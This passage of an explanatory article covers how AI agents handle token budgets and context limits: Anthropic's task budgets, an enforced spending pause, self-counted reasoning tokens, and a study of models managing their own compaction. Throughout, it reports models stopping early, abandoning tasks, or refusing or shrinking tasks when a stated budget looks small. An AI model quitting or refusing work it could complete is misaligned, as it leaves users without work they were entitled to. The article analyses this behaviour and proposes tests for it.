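Anthropic later confirmed the early stopping. Its engineers first tried compaction, which replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. According to Anthropic, this wasn't enough for Sonnet 4.5 on long tasks, so the harness had to start a new agent with an empty context window and notes from the previous one. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* reports that the behavior was gone with Claude Opus 4.5 in the same harness, while the earlier account says that Opus 4.5 "largely" removed it. Neither source gives figures. Opus 4.5 isn't on the documentation's list of models that receive the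 counts, so it may have stopped later because it had no count of the tokens left.

Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* reports that Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 percent on BrowseComp regardless of its compaction budget. The model may have gained little from a larger budget because it wraps up early, but poor summaries could have the same effect. Anthropic presents the result as evidence about which information models keep.

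Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* still warns that Claude may try to finish as it approaches the context limit. For harnesses that compact context automatically, it suggests telling Claude to be as persistent as possible and "not stop tasks early due to token budget concerns". This makes sense when the context window is the only concern, but it could keep an agent working on a task it can't complete.

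Most newer Claude models no longer receive the automatic counts. According to jc-aiwiki, an unofficial site that summarizes Anthropic's guide to Claude Fable 5, developers should avoid showing that model explicit remaining-token counts. If a harness has to show them, the suggested prompt tells the model that it has ample context and should continue. Yet Anthropic also offers developers an optional countdown for Fable 5.

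### How task budgets work

Anthropic introduced this feature, the task budget, as a beta in 2026. The countdown includes all the reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final text for one user message, however many requests the response takes. Anthropic says it wants the model to pace itself and finish gracefully, for example by reporting its progress, instead of being cut off mid-action.

Each piece of text counts toward the budget only once, even though the harness resends the whole conversation with every request. The documentation uses the security audit described at the beginning as a worked example, with a budget of 100,000 tokens.

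| Request | New tokens that count | Budget remaining | Input sent by the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 95,000 | About 20 |
| 2 | 2,800 of tool results, 4,000 of reasoning and a tool call | 88,200 | About 7,800 |
| 3 | 1,200 of tool results, 6,000 for the report | 81,000 | About 13,000 |

The audit uses 19,000 tokens of the budget, but the harness sends about 20,800 tokens of input and the model writes another 15,000. The difference grows quickly in longer runs. If each of 50 requests adds 2,000 tokens to the conversation, the run uses 100,000 tokens of budget, while the harness resends about 2.45 million. Anthropic charges less for repeated input that it has stored, but the countdown still doesn't measure what the run costs.

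A new user message starts a new budget, but the earlier conversation currently counts against it for as long as it stays in the context window. A developer who replies "Continue" after the budget runs out may therefore give the model fewer tokens than the full budget.

Anthropic accepts task budgets of 20,000 tokens or more. The budget is advisory, while max_tokens, the hard cap on each request, truncates the reply. The two are independent. One of Anthropic's code examples sets the task budget to 64,000 tokens and max_tokens to 128,000, so a single reply could reach twice the task budget before being cut off.

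### What a task budget does to stopping

A stated budget can make a model give up even when nothing enforces it. Anthropic's June 2026 documentation warns that Claude may refuse a task, greatly reduce its scope or stop with a partial result if the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding task that would take hours. Refusing is better than using 20,000 tokens on work that will never be finished if the user can't use more, but if the number was a careless guess, the model has abandoned a task it might have completed.

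The June version also describes how developers can make Claude stop early by mistake. Developers can send the model their own figure for the remaining budget, and they need to when they have replaced part of the conversation with a summary. If they lower this figure while still sending the full conversation, the countdown falls too fast and Claude finishes with some of the budget unused. As in Cognition's account, the model responds to the number it receives, even if that number is wrong.

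Anthropic recommends that developers choose a budget by first recording token use on a sample of tasks run without one. They should start from the 99th percentile, the amount that only 1 in 100 runs exceeds, and then try higher and lower values. This keeps the model from giving up on ordinary tasks because the budget is too small, but it also gives most runs far more budget than they need. If the median run takes 40,000 tokens and the 99th percentile is 200,000, a model that tends to use its whole budget could use several times as many tokens as it did before.

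Whether Claude does this is unknown. The documentation doesn't report how task budgets change success, token use or the share of unfinished work, and no one seems to have published an independent test of the feature. Anthropic's announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 mentions task budgets as a way to control token use, but the accompanying chart compares effort levels. According to the documentation, Claude reasons less as the budget runs down. That would save tokens near the end of every run, including runs that end with a difficult decision.

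Other harnesses state budgets in a similar way. *APEX-Accounting* (2026), a benchmark of accounting tasks, converts a dollar amount into tokens at each model's prices. With a $5 budget, the benchmark tells Grok 4.5 that it has 1,041,660 tokens and should submit what it has for partial credit if they run out. It also tells the model how much remains at every step. The paper cautions that differences in spending under the same budget don't show whether extra tokens help or hurt, because hard tasks probably use more tokens and still score lower. A developer who looked only at records of runs with a task budget would have the same problem. To measure the budget's effect, the developer has to repeat the same tasks with different budgets.

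### A spending limit that pauses the run

In July 2026, Anthropic also described an enforced limit for agents that run on its own servers. *Budgets* (Avilla, 2026) demonstrates it with an agent that writes a report on software vendors. The agent's prompt tells it to keep researching until it is confident the report is complete, and doesn't mention a limit.

Avilla set the limit at 10 cents. The agent made 11 tool calls in about 14 seconds, and the platform paused it at 12 cents. The platform checks spending between requests, so the last request can go over the limit. The agent hadn't written anything yet, but its files and conversation were intact. Avilla raised the limit to $5, and the agent resumed where it had stopped, finished the report and ended the run by itself after spending $1.83.

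An ordinary hard cap would have wasted the first 12 cents. A pause preserves the work and lets a person or another program decide whether to continue, so a low limit does much less damage. Making that decision still requires some idea of how the task is going. In the demonstration, the person or program deciding would have had a list of searches, no draft, and no indication that the report would cost 18 times the original limit.

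The limit covers the list price of the model's tokens, including the repeated input that a task budget leaves out. Developers can't currently combine the limit with a task budget, because task budgets don't work on the hosted platform. An agent on that platform gets no countdown from Anthropic and can't prepare for the pause, although it has less need to.

### Counts that the model writes itself

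In August 2025, ByteDance released Seed-OSS, an open reasoning model. The user sets a limit on reasoning tokens, and at intervals the model writes into its reasoning trace how many it has used and how many remain. In *ThoughtTerminator*, by contrast, a separate program inserted such reminders.

The model generates these statements itself, so they can be wrong, and the model in *s1* was poor at counting its tokens. Comparing the stated numbers with the true ones would show how well Seed-OSS counts. Even a perfect count doesn't show whether the answer is right or how much more reasoning the problem needs. Researchers could test how the model uses the count by changing the numbers partway through a trace. If the model then stopped at a different point on the same problem, the count would be influencing its decision to stop.

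### Models that manage their own context

*Letting Models Manage Their Own Context* (Devoto, Vem and colleagues, 2026) did vary what models were told. It compared automatic compaction, which harnesses normally perform when the context window is nearly full, with letting the model decide when to summarize and which parts. The model was shown how full its context was throughout the task, warned near the limit, and told to consider compacting only after using 85 percent of the window.

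The study tested four models on 90 questions about US government finances and 22 machine-learning competitions, limiting the context to between 8,000 and 512,000 tokens to imitate longer tasks. Some models did much better when they controlled compaction themselves. With a 32,000-token context, GPT-6.1 Sol answered 56 percent of the finance questions, compared with 21 percent when the harness did the compacting.

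Removing the 85 percent instruction made most of the models compact much earlier. The table shows the median percentage of the context that was full when a model first compacted.

| Model | Context limit | With the instruction | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 128,000 | About 84% | 29% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 256,000 | 83% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 128,000 | Almost never compacted | 16% |

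Without the instruction, Kimi K3 typically began summarizing after about 37,000 tokens, with 91,000 still free. GPT-6.1 Sol's timing changed less. At limits of 128,000 tokens and above, Kimi and DeepSeek scored about 8 points lower without the instruction than with automatic compaction, probably because their summaries left out useful information. Opus 5.5 compacted even earlier but had no comparable loss.

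Devoto and colleagues call the early compaction context anxiety. They suggest, without testing it, that the behavior may come from training, because Kimi K3's developers penalized runs that exceeded a token budget. The term covers a different decision here. An agent that compacts early keeps working on its task, so the result isn't evidence of giving up. It does show that the effect of a count can vary greatly with the instruction that comes with it, which may also be true of the Budget Tracker.

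The study also tracked what each agent did after its first warning that the context was nearly full, using a limit of 64,000 tokens. Opus 5.5 usually gave its answer, while the other models mostly compacted and continued. At small limits, Opus 5.5 also scored lower than it did with automatic compaction. It may have answered too soon, as Sonnet 4.5 did in Devin. Lost information could also explain the lower scores, because Opus 5.5 seldom compacted and the harness deleted the oldest parts of the conversation when a request was too long.

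### How to test a countdown

A model can pace its work and finish in an orderly way without basing its decision to stop on the evidence, so a test of a countdown has to measure the two separately. Suppose a developer gives the same model a budget of either 50,000 or 200,000 tokens, with no hard cap near either number. The table shows what a well-calibrated model would do on three invented tasks.

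| Task | Budget of 50,000 | Budget of 200,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes 30,000 tokens | Finishes at 30,000 | Finishes at 30,000 |
| Takes 80,000 tokens | Delivers a usable partial result near 50,000 | Finishes at 80,000 |
| Impossible, which becomes clear after 20,000 | Stops at 20,000 and explains why | Stops at 20,000 and explains why |

Anthropic's stated aims concern the second task, where the budget should change the result. A model could meet them and still use up its budget checking finished work on the first task, or keep trying on the third. The larger budget should make no difference on those two tasks, the same principle as doubling the limit on agents whose search tool had failed. The smaller budget also tests for the problem Cognition described, because a model that wraps up too early would leave the first task unfinished with 20,000 tokens to spare.
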